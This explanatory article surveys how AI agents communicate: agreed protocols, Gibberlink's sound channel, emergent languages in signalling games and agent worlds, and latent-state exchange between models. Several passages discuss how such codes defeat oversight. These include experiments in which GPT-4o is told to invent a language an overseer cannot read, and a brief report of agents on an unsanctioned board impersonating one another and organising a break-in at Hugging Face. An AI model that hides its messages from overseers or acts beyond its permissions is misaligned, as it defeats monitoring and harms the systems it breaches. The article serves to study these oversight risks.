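The larger demonstration had 100 agents running on three models. Eighty-five were assistants with requests to fulfil, and 15 offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. Together they handled 1,000 requests. An assistant looked for an existing protocol document after three exchanges of the same kind with the same service. If it had found none after five, it negotiated a new one. A service asked for a negotiation after ten exchanges in natural language. Agents shared their documents through three databases, which passed copies to one another.

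The 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone, nearly five times as much. Negotiation made up only 6% of Agora's bill. Writing programs made up 17%, checking whether existing documents were suitable 22%, and messages in natural language 54%, or about $4.14. If handling a request in natural language cost the same in both networks, roughly one in nine of Agora's requests was still handled that way.

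Chains of cooperation also formed without a central plan. An assistant ordered food from a restaurant agent, which asked a delivery agent for a driver, and the delivery agent checked the roads with a traffic agent. Each agent had information only about its immediate neighbours in the chain. Marro and colleagues call the result an emergent protocol, but people had prepared much of it. They decided which services could contact which others, set the thresholds for negotiation and concentrated the requests in a few busy assistants, which favours any method that benefits from repetition. Every task needed only one round of communication, some of the services were mock-ups, and no agent had a reason to cheat. The experiment is good evidence that agreed formats save money on repetitive work among cooperative agents. It provides little evidence about strangers with conflicting interests, which might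 dispute what a format means or refuse to adopt one that helps a competitor.

Agora's influence since then has been clearest in research. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) discussed the trilemma, and *Beyond Message Passing* rated Agora as one of the few protocols that support clarification, shared context and verification. According to *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026), developers can use Agora as an extension of MCP and A2A, so a company would not have to choose between Agora and those protocols.

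### One delivery in three forms

A format that saves money is not necessarily shorter. Here is the shop's request to the courier in three forms, the last of which the two agents would have to agree on beforehand:

| Form | Message | Size |
|---|---|---|
| English | Please collect a 2 kg parcel from 14 Mill Lane at 3 pm on 9 March 2027 and deliver it to 8 Station Road by 6 pm. We will pay up to 12 euros. | 140 characters |
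| Structured message | `{"action":"request_delivery","weight_kg":2,"from":"14 Mill Lane","to":"8 Station Road","collect":"2027-03-09T15:00","deliver_by":"2027-03-09T18:00","max_price_eur":12}` | 167 characters |
| Agreed code | `D,2,417,82,270309,15,18,12` | 26 characters |

The structured message is the longest, but an ordinary program can find the address or the price in a fixed place, which takes almost no computation compared with running a language model. Agora's weather agents negotiated a format of this kind.

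The code is less than a fifth as long as the English, partly because the numbers 417 and 82 refer to entries in an address book that both agents hold, and the order of the values replaces the field names. Under Agora's rules, the message would also need the hash of the protocol document, which would add 40 characters and bring the total to 66 characters, still under half the length of the English sentence.

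An outsider can read all of the English and nearly all of the structured message, since the field names act as labels. Neither makes clear whether the price includes tax or whether the courier's acceptance would create a contract. An outsider who has only the code might guess that 270309 is a date and that 15 and 18 are hours, but could not tell that 417 is an address or that 12 is a price. With the protocol document and the address book, the code becomes as readable as the other two. An overseer of agents that use such codes therefore has to keep the documents as well as the messages.

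A message's length doesn't determine how secret it is. The shop and the courier could encrypt any of the three forms so that outsiders see only random characters, while both principals can still read the original. Without encryption, the code hides its meaning only from people who lack the agreement, and they could eventually work it out by collecting enough messages and watching where the vans went.

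### Gibberlink

Public alarm about machines talking to one another has often been about how the messages sound. In February 2025, the engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built Gibberlink at a hackathon in London. In their demonstration, which spread widely online, an agent phones a hotel to ask about a wedding, and another agent answers for the hotel. Once each has established that the other is an AI, they switch from English to rapid electronic chirps that no human listener can follow.

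The chirps came from ggwave, a free program that sends data as sound. It plays six tones at a time, each chosen from 16 possible pitches. Each tone therefore carries four bits, and the six together carry 24 bits, or three characters of plain English text. The receiving program identifies the pitches and restores the text. The agents were still composing their messages in English, and anyone who played the video to a device running ggwave could read them.

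Starkov and Pidkuiko gave each agent a tool for switching to sound and told it to use the tool once it knew that it was talking to an AI and the other side had agreed. The agents therefore did not invent anything or come up with the idea of switching.

The tones don't save much time. At ggwave's usual rate of 8 to 16 characters a second, the English delivery request would take about 9 to 18 seconds to send, and a person could read it aloud in about 14. But the agents avoid generating and recognising speech, which takes computing power and can introduce errors. The 26-character code would take only two or three seconds to send as tones. Anyone with the free software could recover its characters from a recording, but would still need to know what meanings the shop and the courier had agreed on.

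## Languages that agents invent as they work

The Gibberlink agents used a code that people had written, but agents can also invent their own, even if they share no language at the start. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest way this can happen, the signalling game, in *Convention* (1969), and researchers still use versions of it to study invented languages.

### How a signal acquires a meaning

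In a signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and a receiver sees only the sender's signal. The receiver then acts, and both gain if the action suits the state. For example, the state might be rain or sunshine, with equal probability. The sender can show a red or blue card, and the receiver can take an umbrella or a hat. At the start, neither card means anything.

The sender can follow one of four rules: red for rain and blue for sunshine, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The receiver also has four possible rules, which makes 16 combinations:

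- In two of them, the players always succeed. Red means rain in one and sunshine in the other.
- In two, they always fail, because the sender uses one of these codes and the receiver uses the other.
- In the remaining 12, the sender shows the same card in all weathers, or the receiver ignores the card, or both. They succeed half the time.

Red is no better than blue as a signal for rain, so the two successful codes are equally good. The code the players adopt is a convention, which each player keeps to because the other does. The number of perfect codes grows quickly with the number of states. With *n* states, *n* signals and one suitable act for each state, there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes, which is 40,320 for eight states.

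The players can settle on a code without discussing it, by repeating what has worked. For example, the sender might have a bag of balls for each kind of weather, and the receiver a bag for each card. Every bag starts with one ball for each option. A player draws a ball from the matching bag to decide what to do, then puts it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same bag.

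Suppose it rains on the first day, and by chance the sender shows red and the receiver takes the umbrella. The sender's rain bag now holds two red balls and one blue, and the receiver's red bag holds two umbrella balls and one hat ball. On the next rainy day, their chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%, up from 50%.

On the next sunny day, the chance of success is 5/12, or about 42%, because the receiver now tends to answer red with the umbrella. Red would succeed a third of the time and blue half the time, so a success on a sunny day is more likely to strengthen blue. One lucky guess about rain has therefore also made blue more likely to become the signal for sunshine.

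Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that when there are two equally likely states, players who learn in this way end up with one of the two perfect codes with probability one. When there are more states, or one state is much more likely than the other, they can get stuck with a code that uses the same signal for different states.

Language-model agents can play the game too, with a record of past rounds in place of the bags. In a July 2026 experiment with eight objects, the form of that record mattered more than the number of signals available. Agents that kept a private notebook coordinated best, scoring about 0.87 out of 1 when they had 25 possible signals. Agents that could see only recent rounds did best with a moderate number of signals and got worse with more, because they lost track of earlier uses. Coordination was fragile with exactly eight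 signals, probably because that left no spare signal when two objects ended up sharing one.

### Agents that started without a language

In 2017, several research groups trained small neural networks to communicate using symbols that initially had no meaning. The networks learned by trial and error over a very large number of games.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni showed two photographs to a sender, which had to indicate one of them to a receiver with a single symbol. The agents learned to succeed almost every time, but their symbols only partly matched human categories. *How Agents See Things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) found that agents trained on such a game could also play it with images of random noise. These agents had probably learned to compare low-level visual patterns, so a symbol that seemed to mean "dog"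 may not have meant that.

Mordatch and Abbeel obtained something more like a language in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*. Their agents moved around a simulated plane, and one agent might need another to go to a particular landmark. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, and combined them into short messages. Such a code is compositional because the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Mordatch and Abbeel encouraged this by rewarding agents for reusing popular symbols, which kept the vocabulary small. When the agents had no symbols, they pointed and guided one another instead.

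In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura, Lee and Batra tested how much such encouragement matters. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, making 64 possible objects. Another agent had to find out two of the three properties by asking questions. With 64 symbols available, the answering agent gave each object its own symbol. This worked perfectly for familiar objects, but the pair identified both properties of only about a quarter of new ones. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to a few symbols and removed the answering agent's memory of earlier turns. The symbols came to stand for individual properties, and success with new objects rose to about three quarters.

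The agents in all these experiments developed codes that were good enough to earn their reward. They developed a code that people would recognise as a language only when the task or the experimenter's restrictions made one useful.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

The best-known story about an invented language also dates from 2017, and it is largely wrong. *Deal or No Deal?* describes two programs, built by Facebook researchers, that negotiated over how to share some books, hats and balls. Neither program could see how much the other valued each item. The programs first learned from negotiations between people, then practised against each other to get better deals. When both learned at the same time, they drifted away from English and produced sentences such as "i can i i everything else".

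The Facebook researchers wanted a program that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. They kept one program fixed while the other practised, to keep the learner using English. News reports that summer wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the programs down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Nobody showed that the garbled sentences had consistent meanings, which a language would need.

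The drift was real, but it happened simply because the training rewarded good deals and not readable English. News coverage still tends to treat strange messages as evidence of a plot. In early 2026, some reports suggested that agents on Moltbook had asked for an encrypted channel to keep humans out. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a former senior researcher at Facebook recognised the pattern from 2017.

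### GlossoGen: a language under time pressure

Today's language models already know English, so two agents can discuss a code and start using it within a few rounds, with no further training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) examined when agents do this, using a platform of the same name for scenarios in which agents have to communicate. By default, the agents cannot run programs or reach anything outside the scenario, so experimenters can repeat a run under controlled conditions.

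The main scenario, SaveVeyru, concerns an imaginary cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colours and is dangerously ill. One agent plays a stranger who is with the Veyru but does not know its anatomy. The other plays a doctor who knows the medicine but cannot see the patient. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the effect of each treatment, and the doctor has to say what to do next. The task is in effect a two-way signalling game, with a penalty for long messages because the Veyru gets worse as the agents talk.

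The agents in *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) began in plain English. In one run, an instruction shrank over several rounds from 151 characters to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. The researchers emphasise that nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and that the agents had no one to hide them from.

The new instruction is about 30 times shorter, but it would reduce computation by a smaller factor. A token covers roughly four characters of ordinary English, so the original took about 38 tokens. An unusual string such as "@D8fB" may need a token for almost every character, which would make the reduction closer to eightfold.

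Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the resulting languages were compositional and productive, so agents could form new expressions from existing parts. This lets a code express many things with few parts. If a doctor had ten treatments, ten places to apply them and five strengths, a compositional code could express all 500 possible instructions with 25 parts, instead of needing a separate name for each.

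Three conditions were essential for a new language to appear:

- The agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently. Without it, English works well enough and a new code brings only the risk of misunderstanding.
- They ran on strong models.
- They had a "postmortem" between rounds, a debriefing in which they could agree on conventions.

The debriefing is the largest difference from the card game, because agents that can talk between rounds can propose a code, while the card players had to find one through lucky guesses. A complete record of the debriefings might also serve as a dictionary for reading the code. It would need constant updating, because the researchers expect such languages to keep evolving, and agents can pick up a language without attending any debriefing.

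### Why weaker models can learn what they cannot originate

New agents actively learned the languages by seeing them in use. Even agents running on weaker models, which could not have started a language, learned an existing one.

The card game suggests why. When neither player has a code, each has to match a partner who is also changing, and they could settle on either of two perfect codes. Once the sender always shows red for rain, the receiver has only one best response and can find it from a few examples. Starting a language in SaveVeyru is harder still, because the agent has to notice that English is slowing it down, devise a system that will cover symptoms it has not seen yet, and judge whether its partner will be able to use that system. A newcomer only has to work out what existing messages mean, and can use the results of each treatment as a guide.

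A population's language depends on its most capable members as well as its typical ones. If one strong agent in a thousand helps start a code, the others may be able to adopt it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that mixed groups can develop abilities beyond those of their weakest members. If a company tests only its cheaper agents and finds that they always write in English, it cannot assume that they will still do so in a mixed group.

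Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by members of the GlossoGen team, describes three problems that invented languages create for the people overseeing the agents. They can no longer monitor the agents' messages for collusion or cheating. They cannot use the messages to find out how the agents reached a result. They also cannot have a person step in for an agent, because the person would not understand what the other agents had been saying.

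### Measuring whether people can read a code

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the languages departed from the models' usual English in ways that made them incomprehensible to humans. However, a message can be far from English and still be legible. A language model's token probabilities can be used to estimate the distance, and both "@D8fB" and a telephone number are very improbable as English, yet people use telephone numbers without difficulty. Measuring legibility requires readers who try to understand the messages, and the result depends on what those readers know about the task.

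In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues tested whether messages could be understood, rather than judging whether they looked readable. A sender and a receiver saw the same ten images, and the sender described one of them. The researchers counted how often the receiver picked the right image and compared that with the success of a reader who did not know about the code. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

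Researchers tested four models that could process images as well as text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. When limited to a single word, GPT-4o made up words without being told to. It called one photograph "Surfdog" and another "Laptopcat", which a person could understand at once, but it also produced "blorple" for a flag. When allowed two or more words, it almost never invented any.

Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to devise a concise language for the images. On a set of flags, receivers that knew about the language reached 89% accuracy with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary English of that length. Receivers that took the messages for ordinary language scored about 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags, and 30 to 40 points lower on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. A reader who does not know that a code exists can therefore still understand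 part of it, but how much depends on the subject.

In another condition, Carmeli and colleagues told the models to invent a language that an overseer would not understand. The receiver either got the sender's language or had to devise its own from the same ten images. Even without sharing a language, two copies of GPT-4o succeeded in up to 71% of rounds on flags and 60% on photographs. That was about 30 percentage points better on average than the best pairs of different models. The researchers infer that similar models can partly work out one another's codes.

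This result does not fit the signalling game well, because the two copies had no history of success to learn from and no agreement. Their similar training must have led them to similar associations. The result also suggests that another copy of the same model may read such messages better than a person can, though an overseer would then have to trust a copy of the model it was checking.

The study measured what models can do on request. The agents wrote their vocabularies before they began to play, which is closer to designing a language than to developing one through use. The models are also old by now, and the weakest, Pixtral, scored little better than chance even in plain English.

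### The dialects of Emergence World

A code may arise more slowly when agents have no single task to finish. Emergence, an AI company in New York, studied this in the second run of its Emergence World experiment, published in September 2026. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, describes eight simulated worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The agents lived there for 16 days, with more than 34 locations, over 120 tools, New York's weather and access to real news.

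The researchers could not understand a large share of the messages in some worlds:

| Model in the world | Messages the researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Close to 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for nearly the whole run |

The share rose steeply within days in the Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds. The Grok 4.3 world collapsed on the fourth day.

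The researchers could work out what some expressions meant. In the GPT world, "clean null" meant a verified absence of a signal that counted as evidence. In Claude's world, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. Agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times for an independent check that settles a dispute. The researchers could not work out other expressions, such as "mouthless action-change". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) quotes the linguist Tony Thorne, who read transcripts and found them "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien".

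The most repeated of the reported phrases was "the ledger remembers", a warning that past actions would count against an agent. Agents used it about 5,000 times. SmarterArticles attributes it to an agent that ran on a Mistral model, and the Mistral world was among the most readable. A phrase can therefore spread widely without making a conversation hard to follow.

The headline on Fernández de Lis's article implies that the agents meant to exclude people, and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) also calls the result a secret language. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent some twenty years studying how groups come to share names for things, disagrees. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), he points out that the experiment showed neither an entirely new language nor deliberate hiding.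 The agents compressed some messages, relied on shared metaphors in others, and used technical jargon that had no clear referent.

Messages of that last kind make the percentages hard to interpret. A person may fail to understand a message because only the agents know its meaning, or because it has no definite meaning. The two cases call for different responses, but a count of messages that researchers could not follow combines them. To separate them, researchers would have to check whether other agents responded to the message consistently. The percentages also need a comparison with human teams, because a stranger who opened an engineering team's chat after two weeks would miss the point of many messages, and might need only a short glossary to follow them.

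Emergence also ran each world only once, so a difference between the GPT and Qwen worlds could be due to the models or to chance. The company analysed the experiment and published the report itself, and outsiders cannot check its judgements because it has not released the transcripts. The experiment is good evidence that jargon can arise without instruction or reward, but the percentages deserve much less weight.

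In a larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and colleagues traced new names through about 2.56 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had seen, especially if they were close to its inventor. In the towns and on the social network, they also favoured shorter names. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which agents need to mention often. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of naming followed.

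Baronchelli and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in which the objects had no distinguishing features that could suggest a name. Separate populations settled on different names, as the signalling game predicts when several codes are equally good.

### Cipher, compressed English or new language

In these experiments, "language" can mean a cipher, compressed English or a new language. A cipher replaces the parts of an existing message according to a rule, and anyone with the key can recover the original. Compressed English shortens or leaves out what the reader can supply from context, as a doctor's notes do. A new language has its own vocabulary and rules for combining words, and its users can say things without starting from an English sentence.

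Different evidence would support each description:

| Test | Cipher | Compressed English | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an outsider need? | The key | English and knowledge of the task | The vocabulary and the rules |
| Does each message have an exact English original? | Yes | Roughly | Not necessarily |
| Where do its grammar and categories come from? | The original language | English | At least partly from use |
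| Do separate groups arrive at the same code? | Only with the same key | Often similar ones | Usually different ones |

Compositional structure alone does not show that agents have invented a new language. If they replaced each English word with a short symbol and kept the word order, they could form new messages in the code and teach it to newcomers, but it would be only a word-for-word cipher that took its compositional structure from English. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to experiments with language models, whose messages may get their structure from the human text the models learned from and not from the task. The paper instead favours agents that communicate through a specially designed channel, with language models used afterwards to interpret the result.

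An experimenter could get stronger evidence by replacing one part of the message "@D8fB" and checking whether the other agent changed exactly one part of its treatment. Repeating this for every part would show what each one means. The code would have a structure of its own if a single symbol regularly stood for something that English needs a phrase to express, or if the order of the parts followed a rule that English lacks.

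*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* applied translation software to codes that agents had developed in games about images. The software learned only from the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, without any matched pairs of messages and translations. If the translation works, the code must group things in many of the same ways as English. A failure is harder to interpret, since the code may differ from English or the sample of messages may be too small.

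On present evidence, these codes differ in how close they come to being new languages. The dialects of Emergence World are mostly English with added slang and technical jargon. "Surfdog" is compressed English, while "blorple" is a new word but not a language. GlossoGen's codes are the strongest candidates for new languages, because they depart from English, have rules for forming new expressions, and are learned by newcomers through use. They are very narrow, however, since agents don't need a past tense or a way to ask about unrelated subjects to treat a Veyru. Nobody knows how far such codes would grow if the agents' work were more varied.

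### Efficiency and concealment

A code that arises to save effort can be as unreadable as one meant to hide something. A code that saves effort should fade when long messages carry no penalty, whereas the use of a code meant to conceal should depend on whether the agents believe that someone is reading. Experimenters can vary both conditions. GlossoGen found that its languages needed pressure for efficiency, which indicates that they arose to save effort rather than to conceal.

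Developers may deliberately reward agents for using compact language. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents a method in which several agents invent short notations for reasoning. The method keeps the notations that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them. A company that adopted it would lower its bills but lose the ability to read its agents' reasoning, even though nobody intended to hide anything. A rule requiring readable messages would therefore raise costs even when every agent is honest.

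An overseer cannot reliably tell what a message is for from how it looks. The message "@D8fB" is conspicuous, so an overseer at least knows there is something to decode. A message meant to conceal something might look like ordinary English, and a count of unreadable messages would miss it.

Agents can also use readable conventions for harm, as the OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board did. In Baronchelli's account of the investigation, words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to have practical effects, and agents had conventions for sharing files and addressing particular members. After some agents impersonated others, some began signing their messages cryptographically, which left the text readable. These conventions helped the agents organise their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did not cause it. Most of the vocabulary was plain English, but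 an overseer could have looked up every word without learning what the agents were using it for.

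## Passing internal states in place of words

Any invented code still consists of tokens, so an overseer can search it for patterns and perhaps learn to read it. In latent communication, agents send each other internal states instead of tokens, so the overseer has only very long lists of numbers to examine. Researchers are developing this method because writing a message token by token is slow and discards much of what the sender has computed.

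### What is lost between a hidden state and a token

Suppose the courier's agent is telling a subcontractor's agent which vehicle to use, and its message has reached the words "send a". The next word passes between the two models in five steps:

1. The sender's last layer produces a hidden state, in this example a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The sender multiplies this list by a large table of learned numbers, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It might give "van" 55% and "bicycle" 45%.
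3. The software picks "van" and discards the probabilities.
4. The receiver looks up "van" in its own table, which supplies the same list of numbers for that token in every message.
5. The receiver's layers adjust the list to fit the surrounding words, and so rebuild part of what the sender had computed.

The receiver cannot tell whether the sender gave "van" a probability of 55% or 99%. The sender could have written "a van, though a bicycle might do", but every extra token requires another run of the model.

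A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. If each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state is stored in 16 bits, the hidden state can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,900 tokens can carry.

The usable information is far below that ceiling. A model computes its hidden state from the tokens it has read, using a fixed calculation, so it can't produce more distinct hidden states than there are distinct texts. If it has read 500 tokens, at 17 bits each, the hidden state can carry at most 8,500 bits about them, and much less if they are ordinary English, which is predictable. The numbers in the list also tend to vary together, and small changes in them rarely affect what the model does. The receiver can also use only the patterns that its own layers respond to.

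If the receiver is a copy of the sender and has read the same text, it could compute the hidden state itself, so sending the state only saves computation.

### Interlat: sending the last layer's hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests Interlat, a direct approach in which one agent plans and another acts. As the planner writes its plan, the software collects the last-layer hidden state for each token and inserts these states into the actor's input, where the lists of numbers representing ordinary tokens would go.

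The states first pass through an adapter, a small network trained to convert them into a form the actor can use. Without the adapter, the actor completed about 4% of its tasks. Du and colleagues also had to retrain the actor.

The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and the actor had 20 steps to finish each one. The larger of the two models tested had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its success rates were:

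| What the actor received | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| A written plan, with an actor trained on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| A written plan, with Interlat's actor | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread as the hidden states | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| Eight compressed hidden states | 66.4% | 60.5% |

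The fairest comparison is with the actor trained on written plans. Interlat beat it by 3.3 percentage points on seen tasks and by 0.5 points on unseen ones, a difference of less than one task out of 134. With a model of half a billion parameters, Interlat's lead was the same on seen tasks but larger on unseen ones, at 6.7 points.

It is also unclear how much the larger actor used the details of the messages. On seen tasks, its success fell to 61.4% when it received hidden states from a different task, which suggests the content mattered. But on unseen tasks, random numbers worked almost as well as real messages.

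Du and colleagues report that compression made communication up to 24 times faster. This figure compares eight hidden states, which took 0.39 seconds to produce, with Interlat's own full-length messages, which took 9.19 seconds, rather than with text. Training the planner to compress its messages cut the time to 0.20 seconds, but on unseen tasks the actor then did slightly worse than with no message. In the version published in July 2026, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that Interlat also beat its baselines when the two models were different. They still describe the work as a feasibility study.

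### LatentMAS: sharing working memory without training

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that needs no training because all its agents run on copies of one model. Most of the agents also reason without words. Each of these uses its last hidden state as its next input, instead of picking a token and using that, and repeats this up to 80 times before handing over to the next agent.

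A hidden state from the last layer does not have the form that the first layer takes as input. LatentMAS therefore converts each hidden state *h* into an input *e* with the formula *e* = *h*W, where W ≈ W_out⁺W_in. W_out is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and W_in holds the input vector for each token. The ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which approximates an inverse for a matrix that has no exact one. Multiplying by W roughly undoes the output step and then applies the input step, without choosing a token in between. LatentMAS calculates W once and reuses it.

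When an agent finishes, the software copies its key-value cache from every layer and places it in front of the next agent's cache. The next agent can use these keys and values in its attention as if it had computed them itself. Only the last agent writes text. The teams had four members, either a planner, critic, refiner and solver working in a chain, or specialists in mathematics, science and code who reported to a summariser.

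Zou and colleagues proved that the transfer is lossless, meaning that the next agent produces the same output as if it had received the earlier agent's output as input. An identical model would therefore get the same information from reading ordinary text as from the parts of a cache that come from that text, so any additional information has to come from the wordless steps.

They tested five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and programming. The headline accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is the average gain over a single model for teams working in a chain. For teams of specialists, it was 13.3%. Over similar teams that communicated in text, the gains were only 2.8% and 4.6%. Compared with those text teams, LatentMAS also used 70.8% fewer tokens in chains and 83.7% fewer with specialists, and ran 4 and 4.3 times as fast.

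The results of the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, show what these averages can hide:

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 50.0% | 12,891 | 421 seconds |
| Chain communicating in text | 53.3% | 38,596 | 2,808 seconds |
| LatentMAS chain | 56.7% | 8,953 | 688 seconds |

Each step up in accuracy represents one more problem solved. LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the text team but slower than a single model, so much of its speed advantage comes from being compared with a slow method. The last agent also wrote almost 9,000 tokens of ordinary text, so a reader could still have followed a good deal of the reasoning.

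Zou and colleagues calculate that a wordless step could in theory be 236 to 471 times as efficient as a token, depending on the model. In practice, the teams used roughly a third to a sixth as many tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 40 to 80 wordless steps and then levelled off or declined.

### Translating caches between different models

Different models store their caches in different forms. *Think Before You Speak* (October 2026) replaced one model's cache with that of a larger or smaller model without accounting for this difference. In every pairing but one, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to about the level of guessing. The exception was a model with 4 billion parameters that received the cache of one with 8 billion and answered 83.5% of the questions on one test correctly. When the larger model received the smaller one's cache, it scored 39.2%.

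Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a translator for each pair of models and left the models themselves unchanged. Both models read the same question. The translator takes both caches and calculates a correction, which the software adds to the receiver's cache:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

F is the translator, and a learned switch determines which layers receive the correction. Keeping the receiver's own cache was essential, as average accuracy was 48.0% with the full method but only 20.7% when a translated cache replaced the receiver's cache entirely.

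Fu and colleagues tested the method with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four multiple-choice tests of scientific and general knowledge, one of them in Chinese. In the main experiment, a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters worked with three senders. Its accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than when the sender wrote it an analysis in text, and the method was 2.5 times as fast on average. With one sender, writing an 80-token message took 1.3 seconds, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

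However, most of the gain in accuracy did not depend on a message from a different model. Fu and colleagues also trained a translator between the receiver and a copy of itself, which had no knowledge to add. Averaged over the four tests, the scores were:

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver with a text message from another model | 42.6% |
| Receiver with the translated cache of its own copy | 46.4% |
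| Receiver with the translated cache of another model | 48.0% |

The translator thus improved the receiver by about 9.5 points without any outside knowledge, and the other model added about 1.5 more. The text-based method received no comparable training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of replacing words with caches.

Cache-to-Cache also requires both models to read the same input, whereas agents usually communicate because they have different information. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) removes this restriction by condensing the sender's whole cache into a summary of fixed size. For one pair of small models that did share an input, the researchers shrank the translator from 956 megabytes to 13 with no loss of accuracy. They have applied for a patent.

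Rossi and colleagues tested the summaries on questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs. They split the two paragraphs between two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and added four irrelevant paragraphs to each. The receiving copy gave exactly the right answer 25.3% of the time with a cache summary and 20.5% with a text message of up to 200 tokens. It also began its answer 8.5 times sooner with the cache summary.

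But when the receiver could read all ten paragraphs itself, it was right only 16.8% of the time. A summary of half the paragraphs cannot contain more evidence than all ten. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters. A simpler explanation is that they trained the translator on questions of the same kind, which would have taught the receiver how to answer them.

### Recovering "latent thoughts"

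Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, tried to separate the useful content of hidden states before sending it. Their statistical model assumes that the hidden states of all the agents arise from a smaller set of underlying variables, which they call latent thoughts. In their example, two agents consider how to get to an airport. Both have a variable for speed, but one also has a variable for luggage and chooses a car, while the other has a variable for punctuality and chooses a train.

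In symbols, H = f(Z), where H is the agents' combined hidden states, Z is the set of factors and f is an unknown function. Zheng and colleagues estimate Z with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. During training, a penalty reduces the number of parts of H that each factor influences. They proved that if f is reversible and varies enough, this method can separate the factors that two agents share from those that only one has. The method succeeded on artificial data whose true factors were known. The same check is not possible for real agents, because nobody knows the true factors behind a language model's hidden states.

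ThoughtComm uses a trained adapter to turn the factors relevant to each agent into vectors, or lists of numbers, which it places before the agent's next input. These vectors supplement the text that the agents exchange rather than replacing it. Training involved only the autoencoder and the adapter, and used 500 example questions.

Three agents then debated mathematics problems for two rounds. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they answered 93.0% of MATH benchmark questions correctly, compared with 75.8% for a rival method that retrains the models themselves and 43.6% for a single agent. Across five models and two benchmarks, the average relative gain over the rival method was 19%. Neither baseline was the same debate without the extra vectors, so the results do not show how much the vectors contributed.

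One vector worked nearly as well as 16, further evidence that the useful content is much smaller than the raw capacity. *Mind meld* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of the researchers work, reports that ThoughtComm did worse than ordinary language on creative and open-ended problems. Zijian Li, one of the researchers, suggested that the vectors may be less rich than language for nuanced discussion.

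### From four agents to a population

All these systems are tiny compared with the populations that researchers expect:

| System | Agents | Parameters per model | Which models can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat | 2 | 0.5 to 7 billion | Similar models at first, different ones in the later version |
| LatentMAS | 4 | 3 to 14 billion | Copies of one model |
| Cache-to-Cache | 2 | 0.5 to 14 billion | Different models, with a translator for each pair |
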